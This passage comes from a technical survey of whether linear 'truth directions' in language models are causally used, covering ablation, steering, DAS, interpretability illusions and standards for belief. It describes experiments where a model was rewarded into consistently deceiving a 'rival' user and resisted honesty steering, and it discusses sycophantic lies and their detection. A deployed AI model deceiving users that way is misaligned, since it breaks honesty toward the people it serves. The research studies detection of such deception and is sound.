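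Alignment is a poor guide because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature adds its activity times its alignment to the probe's score, so a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activity of 5 adds 1. The group selected using both alignment and activity, shown in the first row of the table, had the largest effect.

Ablating the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction did affect what the model said. The experiment shows only that researchers can't find the influential parts of a direction by looking for its largest weights. The evidence comes from one layer of one model.

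Ablating the features that were high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The difference is partly because the model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation. The changes affected 12% of the original "True" answers and 4% of the original "False" answers. The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation didn't make it more honest.

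### What remains after removing a direction

Ablating the whole TTPD direction left more than 80% of the answers unchanged. One possible reason is that other directions hold the same information.

Fabien Roger applied CCS repeatedly, each time removing the probe's direction from the activations and training a new probe on what was left. Removing the first CCS direction lowered the new probe's accuracy only from 92% to 91%, whereas removing the difference in means lowered it to chance.

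The two-number example shows why these results differ so much. Removing the best classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), leaves variation along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 1). The two groups' averages differ along that direction too, so a new probe would be 68% accurate. Removing the difference in means leaves only the second number, which has the same average in both groups, so a new probe can only guess. With thousands of numbers instead of two, the averages differ along many more of the remaining directions, which would explain why Roger's probes lost only one point.

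Roger edited the activations he gave to new probes but did not run the model on them, so his experiment measures how much information remains, not whether the model uses it. If the later layers used only the CCS direction, removing it from the running model would ruin the answers, even though a new probe could still reach 91%. Conversely, a model might still answer well without the difference in means if it could get the same information from another token. In Yu and colleagues' ablations of the 7B Qwen model, removing one direction of several was enough to reverse every answer, which fits the first possibility better.

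Redundancy limits what an ablation experiment can show. If ablating a CCS direction in a running model left its answers unchanged, those answers might not depend on truth, or they might depend on the information that let Roger's new probes reach 91% accuracy. If a new probe performs at chance after the difference in means is ablated, that at least rules out other linear copies in that activation.

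### A truth direction with no effect

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a clear case of an accurate probe whose direction seemed to have no effect. In each round of a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user who is either an "ally" or a "rival" asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters whose meaning changes from round to round, so it can't succeed by always choosing the same letter.

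Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. He then trained two kinds of probe to read the bit just before the answer. He trained the ally probe only on rounds with allies, where the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so there was no way to tell the two apart from its training data. On rounds with rivals, its AUROC at the last layer was 0.006, an almost perfect reversal. He trained the mixed probe on both kinds of round, and its AUROC on new rounds with rivals was 1.000.

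He steered the model at layer 32 of 42 along the mixed probe's direction, with pushes of up to 8.6% of the typical activation length. None of the 1,000 answers to rivals at each strength became truthful, so the true rate at any one strength is very probably below 0.3%.

The model must have used the truth somewhere, because the bit is random and the model couldn't give its opposite every time without using it. The experiment shows only that these pushes, at this layer, didn't change the answer.

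One problem is a floor effect. The model never told a rival the truth before the intervention, and the experiment recorded only which letter was more probable. Suppose the push raised the log odds of the truthful letter from −8 to −5. Its probability would grow twentyfold, from 0.03% to 0.7%, but the experiment would still record no change. Sadeghi and Becker's margin would register the change because it measures probabilities instead of answers.

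Their study also shows that the same direction, applied at the same strength, has different effects depending on how sure the model was of its original answer. They pushed three models towards "I don't know" on trivia questions. Among wrong answers that the model had been unsure of, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Among wrong answers that the model kept repeating, it rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. An experimenter who tested only these confident errors might have concluded that the direction does very little.

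Jayabahu also tested a version of Gemma that had received no rewards and only followed an instruction to deceive rivals. It told them the truth about a fifth of the time, so this rate could have risen or fallen. The small pushes had no clear effect, and the rate stayed between 21.4% and 22.6%.

Larger pushes did have an effect. With pushes of about 70% of the typical length of an activation, the share of truthful answers when the bit was 1 was 37% in one direction and 52% in the other. At an earlier layer, 24, slightly larger pushes moved the share from 0% to 100%. The small pushes had therefore been too weak, and layer 32 was not the best layer to push.

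The same happened with Qwen2.5-14B after training with rewards. A push along the mixed probe's direction changed nothing when it was about as long as the activation, but a push twice that long made 57% of the answers truthful when the bit was 1. Gemma trained with rewards gave at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even with large pushes at layer 32.

At layer 24, the pushes controlled the answer without making the model any more honest. Pushing in one direction made the model always answer 1, whether the bit was 1 or 0, and pushing in the other made it always answer 0. Pushes as long as the activation also take the model far from its normal states, so an effect at that strength is weak evidence about what the model does without intervention.

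### Why the worse probe steered better

At layer 32, pushing along the ally probe's direction changed answers much more than pushing along the mixed probe's, although the ally probe's direction was useless for reading the truth about rivals. In the Gemma model that followed instructions, pushes along the ally probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers when the bit was 1 from 16% to 86%, while the same pushes along the mixed probe's direction moved it from 37% to 52%. In Qwen2.5-14B, a push along the ally probe's direction made every answer truthful when the bit was 1, while the same push along the mixed probe's direction had no effect.

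This is probably because the ally probe partly follows the answer the model is about to give. By layer 32 the model may have finished computing its reply, so pushing along a direction for the reply can still change it, but pushing along a direction for the bit comes too late. The mixed probe may by then be reading a copy of the prompt that no longer affects the reply. Jayabahu leaves open what the ally probe's direction represents, and his experiments don't test this explanation directly.

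The ally probe's success also serves as a check on the experiment, because it shows that a push of a given size at a given layer can change the answer. This check matters most in a variant of the game where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Qwen2.5-14B, following instructions, told rivals the truth 61% of the time when the bit was 1 and 15% when it was 0, so both figures had room to fall. At layer 40 of 48, pushes along the ally probe's direction moved these figures by about 16 and 7 points in opposite directions. Pushes along the mixed probe's direction moved neither figure by more than about 4 points, with no consistent pattern.

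This null result is much stronger evidence than the zeros in the main game, because a change could have been detected and another direction produced one at the same layer and position. It supports the claim that the model hardly responds to the mixed probe's direction there. It is weak evidence about earlier layers, where the model might still have been using the bit.

Jayabahu also tried ablation, but the bit could still be decoded afterwards. This made the ablation incomplete in Canby and colleagues' terms, so it couldn't show whether the model needed the information.

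### A direction for being right

Kazei reports another null result, for a direction that predicts whether Qwen3-1.7B is about to answer a factual question correctly. Unlike a truth probe, which classifies a finished statement, this probe reads the model's activation at the end of the question, before the model writes anything. It was 82.4% accurate over 784 questions at its best layer.

Pushing either way along the direction had about the same effect, which depended on the size of the push. If the direction controlled correctness, pushing one way should have produced more right answers and pushing the other way more wrong ones. The few answers that changed mostly belonged to the same handful of borderline questions.

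The experiment worked for another direction in the same model. Pushing along the refusal direction by about 90% of the activation's length raised the share of wrong answers that opened like a refusal from 10% to 97%. Only 30% became actual refusals, while the others began with a phrase such as "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. This check is less exact than the one in Jayabahu's game because the experiment pushed along the refusal direction at the end of the network but along the correctness direction at layer 18.

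A simpler explanation is that the probe may largely have learned to recognize easy questions. A classifier given only features of the question, including its subject and expected difficulty, was already 80.0% accurate. The activations added 2.4 points overall, and on questions about obscure facts the probe was 2.5 points worse than the best question-only classifier. Pushing the model towards a state typical of easy questions doesn't supply facts such as who won an award in 1968. Kazei similarly argues that any model can produce a refusal, but a correct answer requires a particular fact.

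Li and colleagues' success on TruthfulQA is compatible with this, because their probes found much more information than the model used in its answers. There was little sign of such unused information in Qwen3-1.7B. The same kind of probe did much better on Llama 3.2 3B, where it beat the question-only classifiers by 25 points on trivia questions. If steering failed on that model, a weak probe would be a less plausible explanation.

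### How much a null result can show

A null result counts against use only to the extent that the experiment would have detected use. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model uses a direction and that it doesn't, and suppose the test never shows an effect for an unused direction. If the test would detect real use only 30% of the time, a null result raises the probability that the model doesn't use the direction from 50% to

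$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 59\%$$

If the test would detect real use 90% of the time, the same result raises the probability to 91%. The pushes on the rewarded Gemma resemble the first case because they were weak and the starting rate was zero.

Researchers can detect an effect more often by recording probabilities, choosing questions on which the model isn't already certain, and repeating the test across layers, tokens and intervention strengths. Steering at the same place along a direction known to affect the answer shows whether the method can work there. Researchers also need to check that an ablation was complete, and a linear probe can't rule out nonlinear copies of the removed information.

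Even a well-designed null result applies only to one direction at one place in the network. The same model may respond to a different truth direction, or to the same one a few layers earlier. The clearest evidence against drawing a broader conclusion comes from Jayabahu's game, where the truth direction had almost no effect at layer 32 even though the model could not have played the game without using the truth.

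## Can a direction pass a causal test without representing truth?

Yes, because a model may base its answers on a feature that usually goes along with truth, and steering along a direction for that feature will then change the answers. Steering can rule out features that don't affect the model's answers, but not other features that do.

The words "Banana" and "Shed", planted in film reviews as distractors, have nothing to do with whether a review is positive, so a model has no reason to use them when judging it. Steering along a direction that only separates these words should leave the model's verdicts unchanged, and the direction would fail the causal test. But in the prompt about Alice, she is described as an expert whom everybody copies, followed by the question "What do you think?" A model continuing this text may well copy her too, in which case steering along the direction for her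 opinion will change the verdict and the direction will pass. These are predictions, because Farquhar and colleagues scored their probes by accuracy and not by steering.

### When an opinion outweighs the truth

Suppose a model judges each review by computing the score

$$s = 3a + t$$

Here $a$ is +1 if Alice calls the review positive and −1 if she calls it negative, and $t$ is +1 or −1 depending on whether the review really is positive. The model answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Alice is right about 90% of the positive reviews and 90% of the negative ones. (These numbers are invented, and a real model may not keep the two features apart so neatly.)

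A probe that detects only Alice's opinion is 90% accurate on the reviews. Changing $a$ from −1 to +1 raises the score by 6, while the same change in $t$ raises it by 2, so her opinion has three times the causal effect of the truth. Her opinion also determines every answer, because the score is 4 or 2 when she says "positive" and −2 or −4 when she says "negative". An experimenter who counted changed answers would find that reversing the opinion direction changes every answer and reversing the truth direction changes none.

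The problem remains even with correct training labels. The average of $t$ is 2 higher for truly positive reviews than for truly negative ones, and the average of $a$ is 1.6 higher, so the difference in means (opinion, truth) is (1.6, 2). Adding it to a negative review raises the score by 3 × 1.6 + 2 = 6.8, which equals the gap between the two groups' average scores, +3.4 and −3.4. Measured on these scores, the difference in means has a perfect NIE of 1, but 71% of the effect comes from Alice's opinion.

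Steering adds the same amount to the score whether or not Alice is right, so testing it on reviews she misjudges doesn't help by itself. Patching helps because it copies the direction's value from another text. The table gives the score of a review Alice calls negative after an experimenter copies one component from a review she calls positive.

| Component copied | Alice right about both reviews | Alice wrong about both reviews |
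|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | −2 |
| Opinion | +2 | +4 |
| Truth | −2 | −4 |
| Along the difference in means | +3.5 | −2.8 |

When Alice is right, copying any of these components raises the score. When she is wrong, copying the opinion still raises it, but copying the truth lowers it because the source review is actually negative. The difference in means, which mixes the two features, has a large effect in the first column and a very small one in the second. Only about one in 200 randomly sampled pairs of reviews differs in both features with Alice wrong both times, so researchers would have to construct such pairs deliberately.

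### Steering with text that is neither true nor false

The direction for probable text that Marks and Tegmark used as a baseline steers well but does not classify truth well. They derived it from 10,000 passages written by LLaMA-13B, each with a likely or an unlikely last token. Most of these passages are fragments that are neither true nor false, such as a market report on sweaters that breaks off after "outlook for".

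Steering along the difference in means between the likely and unlikely passages still changed how LLaMA-2 classified statements about Spanish words. The table gives the NIEs, along with that of the best direction for the 13B model for comparison.

| Direction and model | False→true | True→false | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely text, 13B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| Likely text, 70B | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
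| Cities and negations, 13B | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.82 |

In the false→true experiment on the 13B model, the likely-text direction scored higher than seven of the ten directions trained on true and false statements. In the reverse experiment, it scored higher than six of the ten. An NIE of 0.7 alone is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents truth.

An intervention that merely broke the model's answers would give a sum of 1. The likely-text direction gave a sum modestly above 1 in the 13B model and just below 1 in the 70B model. The direction from cities and their negations gave a sum clearly above 1.

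Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 on these translations, so likelihood could have the same role as Alice's opinion. Marks and Tegmark also had a negated set ("The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'"), where the correlation is −0.89, but they used it only to measure accuracy.

Steering the model on the negated statements could show whether the likely-text direction represents how well two words go together. If it does, and later layers then take the "not" into account, pushing towards "likely" should make the model answer "FALSE" more often, because words that go together make the negated statement false. Pushing along a truth direction should still favour "TRUE", but so should pushing along a direction that merely makes the word "TRUE" more probable. Distinguishing between those two would take a further test.

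### A subspace for the verdict

Researchers can also use the intervention itself to find the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, starts from a trial direction and copies the activation's component along it from one run into another. It then adjusts the direction so that the model more often gives the answer the experimenter wants, without changing the model's weights. DAS can also learn several directions at once, which together form a subspace.

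*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 ICML paper, applies DAS to three instruction-trained models asked to verify arithmetic, such as whether 17 + 26 = 43. DAS found a subspace that could steer wrong verdicts towards right ones, as a representation of arithmetic truth would. But on new problems, a probe trained to decode the correct verdict performed at chance, while a probe trained to decode the model's own verdict was 100% accurate.

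These results are compatible because the task has only two possible verdicts. Anything that switches the verdict will correct a wrong one, even if it holds no information about which verdict is right.

The probes' chance-level accuracy also suggests that the model was wrong on the test problems about as often as it was right. If it had been right 90% of the time, a probe that detected only the model's verdict could have been 90% accurate about the truth. The test could separate truth from the model's verdict only because the model was so bad at the task. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that their models were very likely to understand, and on such statements truth and verdict nearly always coincide. Their steering results therefore fit a direction for the model's verdict about as well as one for truth.

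The arithmetic models corrected their verdicts when asked to write out their working before answering. According to the paper, this worked because the computation bypassed the subspace. The subspace was thus sufficient for changing a verdict but not necessary for reaching the right one.

### Waking a dormant pathway

In the examples so far, the model could be using the feature, even though the feature isn't truth. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a different problem, in which an intervention works through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

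Their smallest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and then computes

$$\text{output} = 0 \times \text{first} + 2 \times \text{second} + 1 \times \text{third}$$

The output always equals the input, and the input reaches the output only through the third number. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed.

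Running the network on 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third number from the second run into the first produces (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. We can instead patch the first run along the diagonal between the first two numbers, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The runs differ by 2.83 along this diagonal, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

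The network again behaves as though its input were 5, although the number that normally carries the signal is still 1. The patch took the difference between the runs from the disconnected first number and used it to activate the dormant second one. No ordinary input could produce the activation (3, 2, 1).

A truth direction could pass both an accuracy test and a steering test without involving the part of the activation that ordinarily determines the model's answer. In the earlier toy model, activations were (1, 1, 0) for true statements and (−1, −1, 0) for false ones, and the model answered "TRUE" if the last two numbers had a positive sum. The third number was always 0, so ordinary answers depended only on the second. The direction (1, 0, 1) classifies every statement correctly from the first number alone. Adding (2, 0, 2) to the activation for a false statement gives (1, −1, 2), which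 makes the model answer "TRUE" even though the second number hasn't changed.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody, the model predicts "Mary" as the next word, partly by using the order in which the names first appear. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this order in two places. One was the layer-8 MLP, a block that processes each token position separately and, according to earlier work, contributes little to this task. The other was the main activation that passes from layer to layer, which Marks and Tegmark also used.

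The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100 means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Copied from the other sentence | MLP block | Main activation |
|---|---|---|
| Component along the learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same, after removing the part that the next step ignores | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

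In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the ignored part of the direction, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct preference. Both results suggest that the MLP doesn't normally pass on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the main activation, all three patches had similar effects, as one would expect if the model used the direction there. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the main activation, because everything computed earlier at that position has to pass through it, and checking the direction's role in other ways too.

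### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations vary in many directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may well contain an ignored part. To show this, they applied the removal test to the third number in the small network, which plainly carries the signal.

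The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the third number's direction is (0, 0, 1). The component of this direction along the weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest does not affect the output. Patching with this shortened vector produces only 20% of the intended change, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify even the correct direction as an illusion.

This counterexample depends on using a vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), that has a length below one. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length gives the full output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in this example, although Wu and colleagues expect it to strengthen their point.

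The test still can't identify the right direction in this network. With rescaling, the diagonal direction also keeps its full effect, because the network has only one output and so ignores all but one dimension of the activation. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and the correct direction only 20%. The GPT-2 result is better evidence than the small network's, since the MLP block has 768 outputs and copying its whole activation provides a separate check.

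Wu and colleagues also object to Makelov and colleagues' measure of success. The MLP direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7% but changed only 4.2% of the model's choices. A preference can halve without changing the model's choice, for example when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Wu and colleagues regard the 4.2% result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, and that three components with effects this large would together be enough to change the answer.

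Wu and colleagues also object to a separate experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed the facts a model gives, for example by making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer, and ask for directions to be trained on many examples and tested on others. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and sentence patterns.

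Some of the dispute is about what to call a real explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the small network the labels "disconnected", "dormant" and "faithful" depend on the choice of coordinates, and that rotating the coordinates can swap the labels. For truth probes, the terminology matters less than whether the model's ordinary answers depend on the direction, and the effect of patching along the direction isn't enough to determine whether they do.

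### When a part does more than the whole

Copying the whole activation transfers whatever the model computed at that point. It is a useful reference because it involves no learned direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, noticed that learned directions often have larger effects than copying the whole activation. On CausalGym, a collection of mostly grammatical tasks, the typical score of DAS is two to three times that of copying. It is odd for part of an activation to have a larger effect than all of it, yet researchers usually take a larger effect as better evidence that they have isolated a concept.

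Suppose the activations for two texts differ only in their first number, which is 1 higher in the second text, and the output is the sum of the first and second numbers. Copying the whole activation from the second text into the first raises the output by 1. Copying only the component along (0.92, 0.38) adds about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by about 1.2. The extra effect comes from changing the second number, which was the same in both texts. Copying only the perpendicular component lowers the output by about 0.2, so the two effects add up to the full increase of 1.

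Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this always holds approximately: the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. A part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. If all pairs of texts share the same two directions, the largest possible ratio of a part's effect to the whole effect is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction in which the activations change and the direction to which the output responds. The ratio is 1.2 at 45 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees, copying the whole activation has no effect but a diagonal direction still has one, which is the dormant pathway again.

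DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences from film reviews, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire text did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the text rather than to maximize the effect. This removed most of the excess across 14 models. At earlier layers, the usual version of DAS also had effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model carries a concept there.

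The more researchers optimized a truth direction for its effect, the more this criticism applies. It applies to Yu and colleagues' cones because their search rewarded directions for switching answers. It applies less to Marks and Tegmark's difference in means, because they calculated it from the activations alone. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's simplest case, where the activations of every pair differ along one line, intervening with the difference in means has exactly the same effect as copying the whole activation. But the direction for Alice's opinion would also pass this check, since its effect is real.

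A change to training may also keep learned interventions closer to what a model does naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds a penalty to the training objective for patched activations that depart from natural ones. In one test, this reduced the departures without making the intervention less accurate. The paper also argues that whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. An activation like (3, 2, 1) is harmless if the claim is only that the output can change, but not if the claim is that the model normally changes it this way.

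### Telling truth from its rivals

Defenders of truth directions can best answer these objections by testing cases in which truth and a rival feature predict different outcomes. If the rival is Alice's opinion, these cases are reviews she misjudges. If it is likelihood, they are negated translations, and if it is the model's verdict, they are problems the model gets wrong. Researchers can first check which feature the direction tracks on these cases, then patch along the direction and see whether the answer changes as it should if the direction represents truth.

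Unlike steering, this can produce a result that counts against the truth interpretation even if the direction has a strong effect. In the table of patched reviews, a rise from −2 to +4 would be a large causal effect, but it would show that the direction doesn't represent truth. As with better training data, researchers still have to think of the rival explanation first and find cases they can label.

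A direction that transfers to new topics and sentence patterns is unlikely to encode only a single memorized answer, which was Wu and colleagues' objection to the edited facts. But it may still track another property that correlates with truth in the new task too. For example, the likely-text direction transferred from sweater reports to Spanish vocabulary, where likely statements are nearly always true. The new task therefore has to be one where truth and the other property don't correlate.

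*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses DAS carefully to study how models keep track of which context within a text a piece of information belongs to. It compares the learned subspace's effect with those of random subspaces and a cruder patch, and reports only the margin above them. It also tests whether the subspace works for other types of context. The paper considers only linear subspaces because Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. Even with this restriction, the paper warns that a subspace can meet the training objective without being the mechanism the model uses.

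Stating predictions before an experiment makes its results harder to explain away. For example, a researcher could tell a model to answer "FALSE" to true statements and "TRUE" to false ones. If a direction represents truth and the model applies the instruction in later layers, pushing a false statement towards "true" along that direction should produce "FALSE". If the direction represents the answer word instead, the same push should still produce "TRUE". The researcher can also first measure the effect of copying the whole activation, and be suspicious of any learned direction with a much larger effect.

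To see how much this can matter, suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a direction represents truth and that it represents a rival feature that the model uses. Ordinary steering might succeed 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. A success then raises the probability of truth only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 53\%$$

Now suppose the researcher predicts a reversal that would occur 90% of the time if the direction represents truth but only 10% of the time if it represents the rival. Observing the reversal raises the probability that the direction represents truth to 90%.

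## Would a direction that passes be the model's belief?

A direction that behaved as predicted in such tests would probably represent truth in some form, but it might not be what the model believes. Models process a lot of text written from other people's points of view, and an internal state could mark statements as true without having much effect on what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein, the two philosophers who found that probes failed on negated statements, propose four standards for a belief-like representation in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024): accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each standard is a matter of degree, and they think that the better a representation meets the standards, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

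### Four standards

A belief representation should be mostly accurate on questions that the model ought to be able to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs would explain that. They compare the task to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where we would start with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. Similarly, the test set should include "Paris is the capital of France" but not "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But restricting the test to settled questions also makes accuracy insufficient, because truth and consensus nearly always agree on them.

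Coherence means that the representation respects logic and meaning. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. If it believes that Paris is in France and that Proust was French, it should also believe the two statements joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model can't be confident both that the number is even and that it is odd. Coherence alone is too weak a test, as CCS showed, because claims about an imaginary world can be as coherent as claims about the real one.

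Uniformity requires that the same representation can be read in the same way for every subject. If one direction marked true statements about cities and the opposite direction marked true statements about numbers, the representation would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the standard is partly for our convenience. A model might track truth in a different way for each subject, and then it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation that a probe could read on new topics. They give no separate example of a representation that is uniform but isn't a belief. A direction for whether a sentence is grammatical could be one, since it could work the same way across subjects and have nothing to do with belief.

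The use requirement is that the model combines the representation with other information when it decides what to write, as a person does with a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, the model has to advise someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Pushing the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" should make it recommend the newspaper. This is a stricter test than checking whether the model's answer switches between "TRUE" and "FALSE", because the model has to draw a consequence from the altered representation.

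Use is a difficult criterion to apply because the effect a belief should have depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs, but their outputs are opposite. Researchers therefore rarely have as clear a prediction for a belief as they do for grammar, where changing a noun from singular to plural should change the verb. A model can also make heavy use of something other than truth, such as Alice's opinion of the film reviews.

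In this scheme, classification tests address accuracy and intervention tests address use. Classification tests can also address coherence, by including negations and conjunctions, and uniformity, by including new topics. Intervention tests have mostly covered a narrow form of use. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's experiment as evidence of use, but in that experiment the model drew no further conclusions from its labels.

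### The possibility of being wrong

In Herrmann and Levinstein's summary, Harding (2023) sets three conditions for a probe to have found a representation of a grammatical property. The pattern of activations must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in the right way for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The first condition corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement, and the second is close to their use requirement. They consider the third redundant for truth, because anything that assigns truth values can assign the wrong one.

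Even so, the third condition suggests a test. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A direction for its beliefs should place "Sydney is the capital of Australia" on the "true" side, and a probe along that direction would be marked wrong. A perfect score on questions where the model is sincerely mistaken would therefore be evidence against the claim that the probe reads the model's beliefs. But matching the model's mistakes isn't enough to establish that claim, since a direction for the answer the model is about to give would also match them, as in the arithmetic experiment.

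### A general direction that steers the wrong way

Uniformity and use may favour different directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and on several kinds of lying. It looked for general directions by training on all the data together, then removed those directions from the activations and searched what was left for directions that worked in only one domain. On Llama 3.3 70B, the first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. The specific directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

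The researchers then steered a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

Most of the specific directions raised this margin, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. A rise of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by 1.05, and a fall of 0.07 multiplies them by 0.93. Even on the questions where the model was most confident, the changes were only about +0.10 and −0.11.

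The result also depends on which way the directions point, because the researchers steered with a strength of −2. In their sycophancy data, the lies are the positive examples. If the steered directions follow the same convention, they point towards falsehood, so a negative strength pushes the model towards truth and a truth direction should raise the margin. Under the opposite convention, the specific directions would have raised the margin by pushing the model away from truth. Effects this small would be more convincing if the researchers repeated the test at +2 and with random directions.

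Taken at face value, the result counts against the idea of a single belief direction. The general direction meets the standard of uniformity better than any specific one, but strengthening it made the model slightly worse at a task where true beliefs should help. The specific directions meet the standard of use a little better, but the researchers had selected them for not being uniform. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with features of sycophantic lying, which don't help with factual questions. Consistent with this, steering along the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the margin even more. They also raise the possibility that a general direction is only a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses just the specific ones. A probe could then detect truth across many subjects using a direction that has no separate role in the model's processing.

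### Directions that move with the text

A person's beliefs should depend on the evidence, so a belief direction should respond to relevant context and ignore everything else. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of related sentences. In one example, the model reads that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. It then reads an answer to when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The researchers recorded how likely a probe rated the answer to be true with and without the preceding sentences, called premises.

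Relevant premises had a strong effect. The table gives the average probabilities that logistic regression probes on LLaMA-2-7B assigned to answers to school science questions.

| Training texts of the probe | Answer alone | After supporting premises | After contradicting premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| With premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Irrelevant text also moved the probes' outputs. When the researchers replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences, the output of the probe trained without premises moved about as far as it had with the real premises. The output of the probe trained with premises moved a little over half as far. A rational believer wouldn't revise an opinion because of random characters, so these directions fall well short of coherence.

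Schouten and colleagues also labelled the supporting premises "incorrect". If the model relied on the text, the answer should be no more likely than before, so the probe should give 0.50 or less. If the model relied on what it learned in training, the label should have no effect and the probe should stay at 0.92. The probe trained with premises gave 0.60, much closer to the first prediction, so its direction partly tracks what the text presents as true. In the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made the probes depend more on what the text asserted.

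Schouten and colleagues moved the premises along a truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B and measured the answer's position along the same direction. Pushing a premise towards "false" lowered the probability of answers that followed from it, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of answers that it contradicted. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a changed answer word would be. If the model had only carried the push forward from one sentence to the next, the two kinds of answer would not have moved in opposite directions. It seems to have combined the altered truth value with the relation between the sentences, which is the kind of role a belief should have. But the researchers measured the effect with a probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have written anything different.

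Context also makes it harder to say when a model is lying. In the truthfulness-spectrum study, the researchers collected sycophancy data by first asking a model a science question and treating its answer as its actual belief. They asked again after a user had claimed relevant expertise and named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely distinguished these lies from honest answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

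The probes may have missed a kind of lie, or the model may have changed its mind, since a professor's opinion is evidence. Llama 3.3 70B switched to the professor's answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident or correct to begin with, as a sensible person would when given expert advice. If the model came to represent the professor's answer as true, a probe that read its current beliefs should find no lie. The researchers were able to train a probe that recognized the switched answers, so the activations do differ in some way. That difference might reflect dishonesty, or only the model's earlier preference for another answer.

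### Darwin's beliefs and the model's

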